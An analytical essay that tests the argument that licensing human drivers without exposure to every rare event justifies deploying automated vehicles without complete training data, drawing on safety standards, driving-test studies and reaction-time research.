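# Human driving licences as a standard for automated vehicles

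## The licensing argument and the meaning of completeness

A driving licence is a state's permission to drive on public roads. Applicants usually have to reach a minimum age, learn the rules of the road and take a short driving test with an examiner. Nobody checks whether they have seen a mattress fall from the car ahead or a deer step onto a motorway at night, and most new drivers have not.

An automated driving system is hardware and software that does the whole driving task, within stated limits, with no human ready to take over. Its developer has to persuade regulators, insurers and the public that it is safe enough to carry people. Much of such a system now comes from machine learning, in which engineers fit software to recorded examples instead of writing out its rules. Critics ask how anyone can trust the vehicle in situations that nobody recorded. One answer, the licensing argument,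 is that society licenses people to drive without evidence that they have met every rare event, so it should not require developers to show that their training data contain every rare event.

People have used the comparison with human licensing to defend several claims, some much bolder than others. The dispute centres on the word "completeness", which the engineers who write standards use in a narrower sense than the people who object to it.

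### How a learned system gets its driving from data

A component that finds pedestrians in camera images starts as a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers feed it images on which people have marked the pedestrians, measure the error between its output and the marks, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over the whole training set. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Some developers also use this method for driving itself, training a network to reproduce the path that a human driver took through the same scene.

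Developers continue training driving models after the first release. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that the industry calls the data flywheel. Developers pick out scenes that the deployed model got wrong, annotators relabel them, and engineers retrain the model on the corrected set and return it to the vehicles. According to the paper, Tesla's loop covers over 9 billion miles of human-supervised driving. Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses a second model to flag poor driving across more than 100 million autonomous miles and feeds those cases into a simulator for further training.

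A flywheel of this kind works well for events that happen often, because examples accumulate quickly across the fleet. It works less well for the long tail, the many kinds of rare event that are each unlikely but together come up fairly often. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer with 100 million miles of recorded road data and consider kinds of event that each happen about once in 100 million miles. Many of those kinds will be missing from the data, and together the missing kinds will occur far more often than once in 100 million miles.

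Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of such events, each occurring at random on average once every 100 million miles. The chance that a given kind never appears in 100 million miles of data is e⁻¹, or about 37%, so the data would lack roughly 370 of them. The fleet would then meet one of those 370 about every 270,000 miles. If one in a hundred of these encounters were fatal, the missing kinds alone would cause a death about every 27 million miles. The 1,000 kinds and the one-in-a-hundred fatality rate are invented, but tiny probabilities do add up in this way.

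The sum counts events missing from the data, not events the vehicle gets wrong. A system may act correctly in situations unlike those it met in training, which engineers call generalization. Much of the dispute over licences is about how well a machine generalizes.

Nobody can show that a finite data set covers an open world. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the variability of driving as practically infinite and concludes that some gap between the sampled data and the real conditions will always remain. Even if a data set did happen to contain everything, its owner could not prove it, because that would require checking the data against a complete list of conditions, including those no one has thought of yet. Engineers can stage rare events on a test track, as Waymo has done by having people jump out of canvas bags and portable toilets at the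 roadside, but they can stage only what they can imagine.

Developers can limit the situations an automated driving system must handle by restricting its operational design domain, the set of roads, places, weather and speeds in which it is designed to work. A service that runs only in dry weather in one suburb needs no pictures of snow. This helps a great deal, but the list of possible situations remains open-ended. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) treats motorways as the easy case, where engineers know all the typical objects and how they behave, and still expects vehicles there to run into conditions that nobody tested. In an ordinary car, the driver deals with those. The falling mattress, for example, is within the operational design domain of any motorway system.

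### What safety standards ask for

In the sense that the licensing argument rejects, a training set is complete if it covers every condition the system can meet in use. *SCOUT* (2025), a paper on measuring how well data cover driving scenarios, defines full coverage in much the same way but concedes that exposing a system to every unsafe event is usually impractical. No learned system built so far would pass a standard that required proof of such completeness. The four most relevant documents each handle this problem differently.

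ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers harm from a system in which nothing has broken, such as a camera that loses a pedestrian in low sun. Koopman and Wagner describe how developers working under the 2019 edition searched for triggering events (conditions that expose a gap in the requirements or in the system's abilities), fixed what they found, and added each case to a growing catalogue. The developers aimed for high confidence that the risk was not unreasonable. That edition also had them monitor their vehicles in the field after release, which would have had little purpose if the catalogue had to be complete beforehand. Koopman and Wagner worry that even this softer target may be out of reach, because if there are enough different rare hazards, a developer may run out of money before finding enough of the unknown ones to be confident.

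ISO/PAS 8800 extends that approach to AI in road vehicles. In the introduction to an August 2024 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the committee says it cannot set detailed requirements for reaching "an acceptably low level of residual risk" because AI's uses vary so much and the technology keeps changing. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. The committee asks each developer for a project-specific assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The scope of the published version, as reproduced in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, includes a claim for "the absence of unreasonable risk".

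ISO/PAS 8800 includes completeness as one of several properties that a data set should have. In Abbaspour and colleagues' paraphrase, complete data cover the defined input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data. Their examples of incompleteness are too few images of obstacles close to the car, and no night images for a system that is meant to drive at night. Completeness is therefore judged against the developer's own definition of what the component may have to deal with, which is drawn largely from the operational design domain.

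Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows what this looks like for software that recognises road signs. He lists six features of the surroundings, each with three or four levels: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and how damaged the sign is. His completeness requirement asks for samples of every viable combination. There are 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. His data has 43 classes of sign, so one image of each class in each combination would take more than 74,000 images, and he has about 52,000. Completeness is therefore hard to achieve even against a short written list. Hawkins finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones to make up the shortfall. The six features also don't cover a stop sign lying in the back of a road crew's lorry, so a developer can meet the requirement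 without ever having thought of that case.

The same worked example allows for errors. Hawkins requires the component to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres, and he derives such figures from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. If the component meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the developer has to report that limit to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves others to decide how many misses are permissible. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the document assumes a vehicle-level risk limit has already been broken down into error rates for each component, and argues that no such breakdown exists for cars that drive themselves but may call on a human to take over. This gap is one reason people keep using the human driver as a yardstick.

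Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, developers write a safety case that must address a prescribed set of topics, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. One topic, according to the text at GlobalSpec, is the effect of "potentially inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete, or biased data", including machine learning training data. The drafters evidently expect some incompleteness and want developers to reason about its effects.

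In AMLAS, a step-by-step method for building the safety case of a machine-learned component, developers specify completeness against measurable dimensions of the operating domain. For a car that drives day and night, that could mean images taken at every time of day and under several named kinds of light.

None of these provisions requires proof that the data cover every condition. Developers have to list the conditions that matter, provide data on each, and argue that any conditions not on the list add little risk. This is a serious objection to the licensing argument, because although a teenager never had to prove completeness to get a licence, the standards do not require an automated vehicle to do so either.

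Defenders of the argument can reply that assessors may ask for completeness anyway. Guidance from the University of York calls for assurance that training data give "sufficient coverage of all operating scenarios" in the defined environment, and an assessor could focus on "all" and overlook "sufficient". In aviation, the European regulator EASA devoted one of the three tasks in its research project on certifying machine learning to data completeness and representativeness, according to the *MLEAP final deliverable*. Assessors also have no settled stopping point. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that the field still needs new standards, regulations and testing methods. The reply is plausible, but it is a guess about how assessors behave, based on phrases that a strict reader could stretch rather than on a case in which an assessor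 rejected a vehicle for lack of completeness.

### The argument in premises

Writers on automated driving tend to state one piece of the licensing argument and leave the rest to the reader. Put together, it runs like this:

- **P1.** Society licenses people to drive without evidence that they have met every rare event.
- **P2.** This practice is reasonable.
- **P3.** What makes the practice reasonable for people also holds for machines.
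- **Conclusion.** Developers need not prove completeness for machines.

P1 is hard to deny, and critics of automated driving assert it too. In The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?*, a sceptic says, "People do not learn about all these possible edge cases in driving school."

Koopman and Wagner give a reason for P2. Licensing authorities can make do with a minimum age, supervised practice and a brief examination because society has long experience of how human abilities develop, and because drivers must carry insurance. The test itself provides little of the assurance. Another, less flattering reason is that daily life in many places would become unworkable if the state demanded much more. This reason applies poorly to a robotaxi, since a human driver could do the same job.

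The argument therefore depends on P3, and whether P3 holds depends on the reason for accepting P2. One reason is that no driver can encounter every rare event in advance, so if a licence required it, nobody could qualify. This applies equally to machines and people. Another reason is that the examiner can presume a great deal about a human candidate. For example, a person can know to slow down when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may be running after it, without having been taught this in a driving lesson. Whether an examiner can presume the same of software is an empirical question about that software, and Koopman and Wagner see no way for a test alone to settle whether a machine has mature judgement.

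The sceptic in The Gradient accepts P1, rejects P3 and draws the opposite conclusion. The sceptic argues that because nobody knows how to build common sense into a computer, developers must "anticipate and code every possible situation". This is a demand for completeness, so the licensing argument has at least one real opponent. The demand is too strong, because a system without human common sense may still generalize to some extent, and it can slow down or pull over when its sensors return something it cannot classify. The sceptic does show that P3 needs evidence about the particular machine, which a comparison with teenagers does not provide.

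### Three conclusions of rising strength

People who invoke the driving licence end up in different places:

1. Completeness is not required.
2. A road test is enough.
3. A crash rate below the human one is enough.

If completeness is not required, a vehicle may be fit for the road even though nobody has proved that its data cover everything. Under the claims about the road test and the crash rate, meeting a particular condition is sufficient. Showing that one condition is unnecessary does not show that another is sufficient. P1 to P3 concern only what society does not ask of human drivers, so they can show at most that completeness is not required, and only as far as P3 holds.

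Alexandr Wang comes close to this modest version. In *Automakers must decide how much uncertainty is acceptable for autonomous vehicles* (2018), he complained that "there's a double standard in our expectations when it comes to humans and machines". Wang, who was chief executive of Scale, a company that sells data for training AI, also wrote of infinite edge cases on the roads. But he accepted the double standard as a fact about the public rather than asking for equal treatment, and suggested that automated cars may have to be ten times safer than people to win wide acceptance. Koopman and Wagner also reach the modest conclusion, without relying on the licence. Instead of "likely unattainable conclusive proof" of safety on the first day, they would ask for as much testing as is practicable, rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture and a firm commitment to learn from vehicles in service.

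Koopman and Wagner list the road test among the commonly proposed criteria for deployment and cite Vint Cerf, the internet pioneer, as an example. Cerf wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2018 that he has to pass a test every few years to drive in Virginia, and asked, "Shouldn't a self-driving car be required to do the same thing?" He disclosed that he works for Google, a sister company of Waymo, and praised Waymo for testing its cars more thoroughly than any state tests people. Nearly the same question, with a 16-year-old in Cerf's place, was the headline of an earlier New York Times op-ed quoted in EE Times' *When Your Teenage Robot Can Drive* (2019). Both texts make the test a minimum, whereas a developer would need the claim that a vehicle which passes needs to show nothing more. That claim depends on the further premise that a pass reveals as much about a machine as it does about a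 person, which is a much more demanding form of P3.

In the World Economic Forum's *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test*, from February 2018, a developer of autonomous shuttles proposes putting human drivers and driving software through the same scenarios many times. A car that does as well as people or better, the developer writes, "can be certified as safe for the road". This proposal compares test results. The version based on crash rates is called positive risk balance, which Koopman and Wagner trace to the 2017 report of a German government ethics commission. Under that standard, the automated car should cause fewer deaths per mile than comparable cars with human drivers.

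This position, whatever its merits, does not follow from the licence. Examiners do not ask for a crash rate, and a new driver does not have one. The position needs a separate premise, that what matters is total harm compared with human driving, and then a measurement of that harm. Koopman and Wagner point out that this is circular, because only driving at scale can supply the figures that are supposed to justify driving at scale. The shuttle developer did not rely on equivalence with human drivers either. The same article calls for tests "more rigorous" than those for human drivers, on the reasoning that an examiner cannot count on a machine to have instinct, reflexes or a sense of self-preservation.

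## What a human driving licence tests and what it leaves out

The first two premises of the licensing argument are about people: the state licenses them without evidence on every rare event (P1), and it is reasonable to do so (P2). Licensing rules vary from place to place, so it helps to go through two sets of them part by part. California puts new drivers under 18 through graduated licensing, a scheme in which the state grants full driving rights in stages. Great Britain relies mainly on its tests. (Northern Ireland runs a separate system.)

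### The parts of a licence

California's Department of Motor Vehicles writes the *California Driver's Handbook*, which contains the state's rules, for applicants. In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs the tests, and its guidance for examiners is *Car driving test*.

| Part | California | Great Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum age | 15½ for a learner's permit, 16 for a licence | 17 |
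| Eyesight | Vision test | Reading a number plate at 20 metres in good daylight |
| Knowledge | Knowledge test; under-18s also take a driver education course | Theory test, including a hazard perception test |
| Supervised practice | Under-18s: 50 hours, 10 of them at night, plus professional training. Adults: no set hours | No set hours |
| Road test | Turns, stops, lane changes, reversing, driving on ordinary streets | 38 to 40 minutes, with one parking or reversing manoeuvre; an emergency stop in one test out of seven |
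| Limits after the test | Under-18s: no driving from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. in the first year, and no passengers under 20 without an older licensed driver in the car | None as of late 2025 |

The age limits do not directly address rare events. They are a proxy for judgement, which neither test measures well. The eyesight checks are just as general, since reading a number plate in daylight does not show how well someone sees in fog or glare.

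A written test can cover situations that an examiner could never arrange on the road, such as a burst tyre, but a correct answer shows only that the candidate knows what to do. Britain's hazard perception test is somewhat closer to driving, since candidates watch clips of road scenes and respond when they see a hazard developing. According to *Hazard perception testing*, an early British evaluation, researchers staged some of the material for the test and filmed the rest as it happened on the road. The clips therefore contain events that somebody imagined or happened to film, much like an automated-vehicle developer's data.

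During the road test, the examiner can assess only how the candidate handles situations that happen to arise. In its introduction to the *Driving Test Criteria*, California DMV tells applicants that the test is "not designed to trick you". The criteria list critical errors, any one of which fails the candidate. A few of these involve uncommon situations, such as passing a school bus with flashing red lights or not pulling over for an emergency vehicle, which most candidates will not encounter during the test. The criteria reserve freeway driving for supplemental tests and include no emergency-braking exercise.

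The British driving test includes an exercise for sudden danger, the emergency stop, but the candidate knows it is coming. Under DVSA's *Driving test prompt cards*, the examiner asks the candidate to pull up and then explains what to do. Examiners also have to hold the exercise in slower areas. DVSA's *Trialling changes to the driving test* gives this as a reason for cutting the exercise from one test in three to one in seven, because looking for slower streets kept test routes away from fast and rural roads.

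The agency made that change permanent in November 2025, after a trial at 20 test centres. DVSA's *Making adjustments to the driving test* (2025) explains that high-speed roads pose some of the greatest risks to new drivers. The agency now tests a rare emergency less so that it can spend more time on a common danger, which is a sensible use of 40 minutes. The announcement cites examiners' favourable comments and the new routes as signs of success. It gives no crash figures, but the trial had ended only a month earlier and could hardly have produced any.

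A Californian can pass with up to 15 errors on the scored manoeuvres, provided none is critical, according to California DMV's *Driving Performance Evaluation Score Sheet* (2022), and a British candidate can pass with 15 minor faults. By DVSA's own account, a licence certifies the basics. The agency tells examiners to look for a competent and considerate driver who is not a danger to others "at the time of the test", and adds that it would be unreasonable to expect a novice to have "the degree of skill and road sense of a seasoned driver".

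### How many rare events a learner meets

Supervised practice is the only part of the licensing process long enough for a learner to meet many unexpected events. A learner who drives for 50 hours at an average of 25 mph covers 1,250 miles, which gives a 1 in 8,000 chance of meeting an event that happens once in every 10 million miles. Over a road test of about 17 miles, the chance is roughly 1 in 600,000.

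Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare event, each occurring once in 10 million miles. A learner would meet an average of 0.125 of them before the test, and about 88% of learners would meet none. Practice with a parent therefore covers almost none of these events.

Experience doesn't fix this either, and P1 is nearly as true of people who have driven for 50 years as it is of new drivers. A person who drives 700,000 miles in a lifetime would meet about 70 of the 1,000 kinds. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but the share that one driver meets stays the same however many kinds there are. A fleet of automated vehicles could cover 700,000 miles in weeks.

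### Whether the road test predicts crashes

A short test might still do a lot of good if it identified the people who are going to crash. California studied this unusually thoroughly in the 1990s, when it developed a longer road test with standard scoring and a freeway section.

Hagge (1994), in *The California Driver Performance Evaluation Project*, had two examiners score each candidate independently, one from the front seat and one from the back. Their pass or fail decisions agreed well, with a reliability of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reliability accounting for differences between both examiners and routes was 0.78 for the new test and 0.60 for the old one. The new test failed 48% of first-time applicants but only two (5%) of a comparison group of 38 experienced drivers with clean records, all volunteers from the department's offices or a motoring club.

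California's Driving Performance Evaluation road test gave fairly consistent results. *An Evaluation of the Impact of California's Driving Performance Evaluation Road Test* (Gebers, Romanowicz and Hagge, 1998) examined whether it also reduced crashes. The state had introduced the test at 30 offices in southern California while comparable offices in the north kept the old one. The study covered about 394,000 people who applied before or after the change in the two regions, and compared their records over the two years after they applied. The adjusted share who had an accident fell from 11.5% to 11.1% in the south and from 12.2% to 11.8% in the north. The two falls differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.62). The study also found no significant effect on fatal and injury crashes or on traffic citations.

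The researchers concluded that it was hard to recommend the freeway section, which cost more and had shown no benefit, but they wanted the more reliable scoring method adopted statewide. The study compared a longer test with a shorter one, so it cannot show what would happen if California abolished the test. Its results do make it hard to argue that a somewhat harder test improves safety much.

Other trials had similar results. California DMV's *An Evaluation of Waiving the Driving Tests for Selected Graduates*, an older study, found that students from commercial driving schools scored higher on the road test than students taught in public schools but had just as many accidents. DVSA's *The driving test trial* summarises a British comparison of a revised test with the existing one. Which version people passed made no difference to the collision risk they reported afterwards.

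Test results are weakly related to later crashes. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, linked licensing and police records for 136,643 first-time applicants under 25 in Ohio. Each failed attempt before passing was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months (95% confidence interval 4% to 18%) and 8% more over the first year. They adjusted for age, neighbourhood income and education, and time on a learner's permit, but had no data on miles driven. Even at face value, the difference is small. New drivers in the sample had about 30 crashes per 1,000 people in two months, and one extra failure would raise that to about 33, which is too little for an examiner to tell which individuals will crash.

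A driving test shows what candidates can do while an examiner is watching, but crashes also depend on what they choose to do later. After following 809 learners, researchers at the British Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) tentatively suggested that some people may pass with adequate skill but still have a high accident risk because of their motivation, and that examiners may be able to spot them from cues in their driving. The test may also measure the wrong skills. According to *Evaluation of a new learning to drive syllabus and process*, Helman, Grayson and Parkes suggested that training had concentrated on vehicle control, which people need to pass but which may have little to do with collision risk.

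### Hazard perception and graduated licensing

If vehicle control is the wrong skill to test, hazard perception, the ability to spot trouble early, is a better candidate. TRL set out the case for adding it to British licensing. Several studies had linked poor hazard perception to higher accident risk, and trained learners scored about as well as experienced drivers. If the skill matters and people can learn it, testing it gives them a reason to do so.

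Evidence linking hazard perception scores to crashes is mixed. In the early British evaluation, scores were related to accident risk in the expected direction, but not to a statistically significant degree. *VicRoads Hazard Perception Test* found that the test used in the Australian state of Victoria had low reliability, partly because it was short. Its scores nevertheless helped to identify new drivers who went on to have fatal and serious-injury crashes.

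*Cohort II*, the large study of the British driving test, began with 42,851 learners and covered the period in which the government introduced hazard perception testing. Researchers surveyed more than 10,000 of them six months after they passed, but fewer than 2,000 after three years. They warn that the associations they found, including those between training and accidents, are not necessarily causal. Nobody assigned learners at random to take the hazard perception test or skip it. The British evidence therefore gives reasonable grounds for having the test, but no firm figure for how many crashes it prevents.

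The evidence for graduated licensing is stronger. A review by TRL found that it considerably reduced new drivers' collision risk, most of all for the youngest, and recommended that every jurisdiction consider it. TRL did not expect driver training to reduce collisions directly, except for training in hazard perception. In California, 16-year-old drivers caused 17% fewer crashes in the three years after the state's graduated licensing law came in, and carried about a quarter fewer teenage passengers.

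Graduated licensing works largely by keeping novices out of risky situations. For example, it keeps them from driving at 2 a.m. rather than teaching them to handle a drunk driver on the wrong side of the road. Engineers do something similar when they restrict an automated vehicle's operational design domain.

Limits on how much new drivers drive in the dark or carry friends seem to need the force of law. TRL's *Driver2020 Summary of Findings* reports a British trial that randomly assigned over 28,000 learners and new drivers to extra support or to a control group. One group of new drivers made a mentoring agreement that encouraged them to set these limits for themselves, and another got feedback on their driving from a device in the car. None of the interventions reduced collisions.

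Ohio requires applicants under 18 to complete 24 hours of instruction, 8 hours with a professional and 50 hours of practice, but requires none of this from applicants aged 18 or over. Walshe and colleagues found that people licensed at 18 had the highest crash rate of any age group in the study, with 40.6 crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first two months, against 26.0 for those licensed at 16. Adjusting for income and test history narrowed the difference, but the rate for those licensed at 16 was still 27% lower. Because almost no adult applicant had taken the training, the study cannot separate its effect from the effects of age, the restrictions on younger drivers, and how much each group drove. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, the published plan for a randomised trial in Pennsylvania with about 1,000 learners aged 16 and 17, responds to the same gap in the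 evidence.

### The first months of driving alone

New drivers are most likely to crash just after they get their licence. According to *Evaluation of a new learning to drive syllabus and process*, the average British driver who starts at 17 is 50% less likely to have a collision after one year than in the first six months. *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving* describes the same steep early fall among people who start at other ages, with some evidence that experience matters more than age. In Ohio, new drivers had about 15 crashes a month per 1,000 drivers in the first two months and about 11 a month over the rest of the year. This drop is smaller, but the rate is per driver rather than per mile, and novices may drive more as the year goes on.

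*Simulator Pre-Screening of Underprepared Drivers Prior to Licensing On-Road Examination* cites research that attributes most early crashes by newly licensed drivers to poor skills, inexperience and inattention rather than deliberate risk-taking. These drivers had passed the road test. In practice, a licence lets people finish learning on public roads, at risk to themselves and others.

New drivers improve too quickly for rare events to account for it. A new driver who covers 6,000 miles in the first year has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of meeting a given event that happens once in 10 million miles. The halving of the crash rate must therefore come from ordinary driving, through skills such as scanning better, leaving larger gaps and anticipating what other people are about to do. This is the best evidence for P2. People become much safer without anything close to complete exposure, so requiring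 it before they start would have little to do with how they become safe.

The fall in crashes doesn't show that drivers handle rare events well, because it is mostly a fall in common crashes. A driver could improve greatly at junctions without getting any better at reacting when a mattress comes off the car ahead.

### What restrains drivers after they pass

The state can still ban or retest drivers after licensing them. In Britain, a driver who collects 12 penalty points within three years normally faces a ban, and one who collects six in the first two years after passing loses the licence and has to take the tests again. After some bans, drivers have to take an extended test of about 70 minutes, according to *What happens during the test*, the government's guide for candidates. California can also suspend drivers who collect too many points. *Older Drivers* (Access, 2016) describes a shift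 in many countries and a few US states from retesting everyone above a certain age to retesting drivers of any age who have had serious crashes or repeated violations.

Drivers also have financial and legal reasons to be careful. They have to carry insurance, which costs more after a crash, and they can face a civil claim or prosecution. In California, a parent or guardian has to sign a minor's application and accept financial responsibility, and can have the licence cancelled later. A minor who is legally independent of their parents has to file proof of insurance instead, according to the California DMV's *Instruction Permit Requirements*.

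Penalties such as licence points come after something has gone wrong, and they mostly address ordinary bad driving, not a failure to prepare for rare events such as landslides. A driver's fear of injury works before a crash, and it is the only control in the system that extends to rare situations no examiner or legislator thought of. Drivers who cannot make sense of what is ahead will usually slow down because they could be hurt. Fear doesn't help a novice who hasn't noticed the danger, and it probably doesn't restrain everyone equally. An automated driving system has no such fear, and its developer's fear of lawsuits or a lost permit can affect the vehicle only through decisions that engineers made beforehand.

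### Justified or only tolerated

This practice is arguably justified. No test can expose a candidate to every situation, and California's experiment suggests that a harder test would prevent few crashes. New drivers improve quickly through ordinary driving, and law, insurance and fear restrain them in the meantime. On this reading, P2 is true, and regulators who ask for no evidence on rare events are sensible.

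But all of those reasons except the impossibility of complete exposure are findings about people. Regulators have watched generations of novices improve. A developer who wants to rely on P2 would have to show that the machine's failures also become rarer with use, and that something makes it cautious in situations its engineers did not foresee.

The other reading is that states know new drivers are dangerous and accept the danger because people need to travel. The exceptions to California's rules for under-18s are good evidence for this. A provisional driver with a signed note may drive after 11 p.m. or carry young passengers if work, school, a medical need or a family member's need requires it. Driving at midnight is no safer for a 16-year-old who is coming home from a job, but the state has decided that the job matters more than the risk.

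The rules are even looser for adults. Ohio exempts 18-year-olds from training although they crash the most. Walshe and colleagues worry that extending the requirement would make driving harder to afford for people in poorer areas. Instruction, permit and licence already cost $400 to $550 in Ohio. Fosse 107's *Driving test changes announced with more focus on faster and rural roads* reported that campaigners in Britain were again calling for graduated licences in November 2025, while the government struggled with a backlog of more than 600,000 driving tests.

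If the practice is only tolerated, P2 fails as a claim about safety. The practice is then a concession to people who would otherwise lose work, schooling or medical care, and a developer can claim it only where the same need exists. An ordinary robotaxi trip doesn't qualify, because a human driver could make it. The case is stronger for passengers who cannot drive themselves, such as blind people, particularly where there are no buses or taxis. Even then, the need would justify accepting some extra risk, but someone would still have to find out how much.

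The two readings fit different parts of licensing practice. States are justified in not asking learners for evidence about rare events, because no learner could supply it and people become safer anyway. They mostly just tolerate weak ordinary driving skills, since graduated licensing reduces crashes, yet many places exempt adults from it or don't use it. P2 survives because it concerns only rare events. But the same evidence counts against the stronger claim that a road test is enough. Even for people, passing the test accounts for little of their eventual safety, so an automated vehicle that passed would have shown only the least important part of what makes human drivers safe.

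## Common sense and how drivers handle what they have never met

The licensing argument requires that whatever makes it reasonable to license people also holds for machines (P3). That premise fails if part of the reason is something human applicants already have before the test and machines lack. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, has been making this objection since 2016. He wrote then that a road test is only half of the formula for a licence, and that the other half is "being 16". A 12-year-old who handles a car brilliantly and knows every rule still can't get a licence, and Koopman knew of no US state that would give a 12-year-old a learner's permit.

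Koopman's *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) explains that the age requirement for a licence in effect stands in for abilities that examiners never test. They assume that a 16-year-old can cope with ambiguity, can think about consequences and will become more careful when a situation turns unpredictable. Koopman gives the example of a lorry that has broken down on a two-lane road. Waiting behind it could take hours, so most people would check for oncoming traffic and go round it, crossing the double yellow line, which the usual rules forbid. He thinks that 16-year-olds have good enough judgement, though not wisdom, and that nobody knows how to establish the same about software.

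### What the examiner knows beforehand

Maturity is an awkward requirement for software, so Koopman's point is easier to assess as a claim about reference classes. A reference class is the group that someone uses to judge an individual they know little about. An examiner knows little about a particular 17-year-old candidate but a great deal about 17-year-olds in general, because millions of them have gone on to drive and insurers have recorded the results. A new software system belongs to no group with such a record.

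A hypothetical example shows how much a candidate's group matters. Suppose that 95% of teenage applicants would cope adequately with situations they have never met, and that adequate candidates pass the road test 60% of the time and inadequate ones 30%. A teenager who passes then has a 97% chance of being adequate. If a software system takes the same test and the assessor can put its chance of being adequate no higher than 50%, a pass raises that chance to at most 67%. Both candidates passed the same test, so the difference comes entirely from what the assessor knew beforehand.

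*From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* makes a similar point about ethics. It argues that society presumes, "rightly or wrongly", that people have enough common sense to behave ethically in situations beyond the driving test, and that automated vehicles probably should not get the same presumption. If the presumption about people is wrong, the right response might be to test people harder rather than to excuse machines.

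Every car in a fleet can run the same software, so the fleet's record is evidence about that driver, which an examiner never has for a teenager. After a hundred million miles, the developer can judge how the software handles common situations from its own record, without relying on the records of similar drivers. But developers keep changing the software, and an old record may not describe the new version. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, raises this problem about the Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. If the fault was new in autumn 2025, Waymo's cars had driven their earlier safe miles with different software, and those miles did not predict the fault.

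Instead of age, Koopman would accept evidence that the developer engineered the system rigorously, as developers of other life-critical software must. This answers his objection but gives up the comparison with the licence, since licensing authorities don't inspect how a teenager was brought up.

### A mattress on the car ahead

EE Times illustrated the objection with a mattress coming loose from the roof of the car in front. A human driver should see the danger and change lanes or drop back. If the mattress is already in the air and there is nowhere to go, the driver should run over it.

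A driver who sees a mattress flapping on the car ahead makes several inferences without noticing. A mattress is large and light, so wind gets under it. An edge that flaps now will probably flap harder, and the straps are unlikely to tighten on their own. The driver in front may not know about it. If the mattress comes off, it will land behind that car, where the watching driver is about to be. Because it is soft, hitting it is probably better than swerving at speed into a lane that may be occupied. Few driving instructors cover any of this. People know it from moving house, windy days and having tied things down badly.

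These inferences are valuable because drivers make them before the event. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph when the mattress falls onto the road and stops immediately, and the driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road.

| Driver | Gap to the car ahead | Delay before braking | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person taken by surprise | 2 seconds (58 m) | 1.5 seconds | Hits the mattress at 57 mph |
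| Fast machine, no anticipation | 2 seconds (58 m) | 0.2 seconds | Hits the mattress at 24 mph |
| Person who noticed the flapping and dropped back | 4 seconds (116 m) | 1.5 seconds | Stops 12 m short |

A quick reaction helps a great deal, but a slower driver who saw the hazard coming does even better. A machine that both noticed the flapping and reacted quickly would do best.

A learned system could come to drop back from a car with a loose load in several ways, each needing different training. A detector that knows only cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians may draw one box around the car and its load, with nothing to show that the load might fall off. To distinguish the two, it needs examples in which people have labelled loads as separate objects. A network trained to copy human drivers needs enough recordings of people dropping back from flapping loads to link their response to the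 flapping rather than to brake lights that happened to come on at the same time. A model that has also learned from text and pictures on the internet has probably come across mattresses, wind and bad knots already, but it still has to use that knowledge to increase the gap within a second or two.

Engineers can also avoid the need for inference. A rule could keep the car further back from any vehicle with an odd outline, whether it carries a ladder, a canoe or a mattress. If a mattress falls onto the road, a laser scanner can detect that something large is in the lane without identifying it. But the rule covers only what an engineer thought of, and the scanner can't determine whether the object is safe to drive over, which depends on whether it is a mattress or a fridge.

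Another kind of common sense concerns other drivers. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (Gibea and Uszkai, 2026) describes it with phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, meaning the ability, gained through experience, to make decisions that suit the context, especially when drivers have to coordinate. For example, drivers flash their headlights to let someone merge and switch on their hazard lights to say thank you. A fleet encounters such habits daily and can learn them from recordings, so they are less of a problem for the licensing argument than the mattress is.

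### How people respond to surprise

Koopman says that people "do remarkably well" when completely unexpected things happen, but experiments show that surprise slows their initial reaction. Olson and Sivak (1986), in *Perception-response time to unexpected roadway hazards*, had people drive over the crest of a hill and find, without warning, a block of yellow foam in their path. 95% of them reacted within about 1.6 seconds. Green (2000), in *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, reviewed many studies and estimated typical reaction times of about 0.7 seconds for an expected signal, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but familiar signal, such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for something that suddenly moves into the driver's path.

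Human drivers also make bad choices. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, estimated in *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris* (2016) that debris contributed to more than 200,000 police-reported crashes in the United States from 2011 to 2014. Those crashes killed about 500 people, and in nearly 37% of the deaths the driver had swerved to avoid the object.

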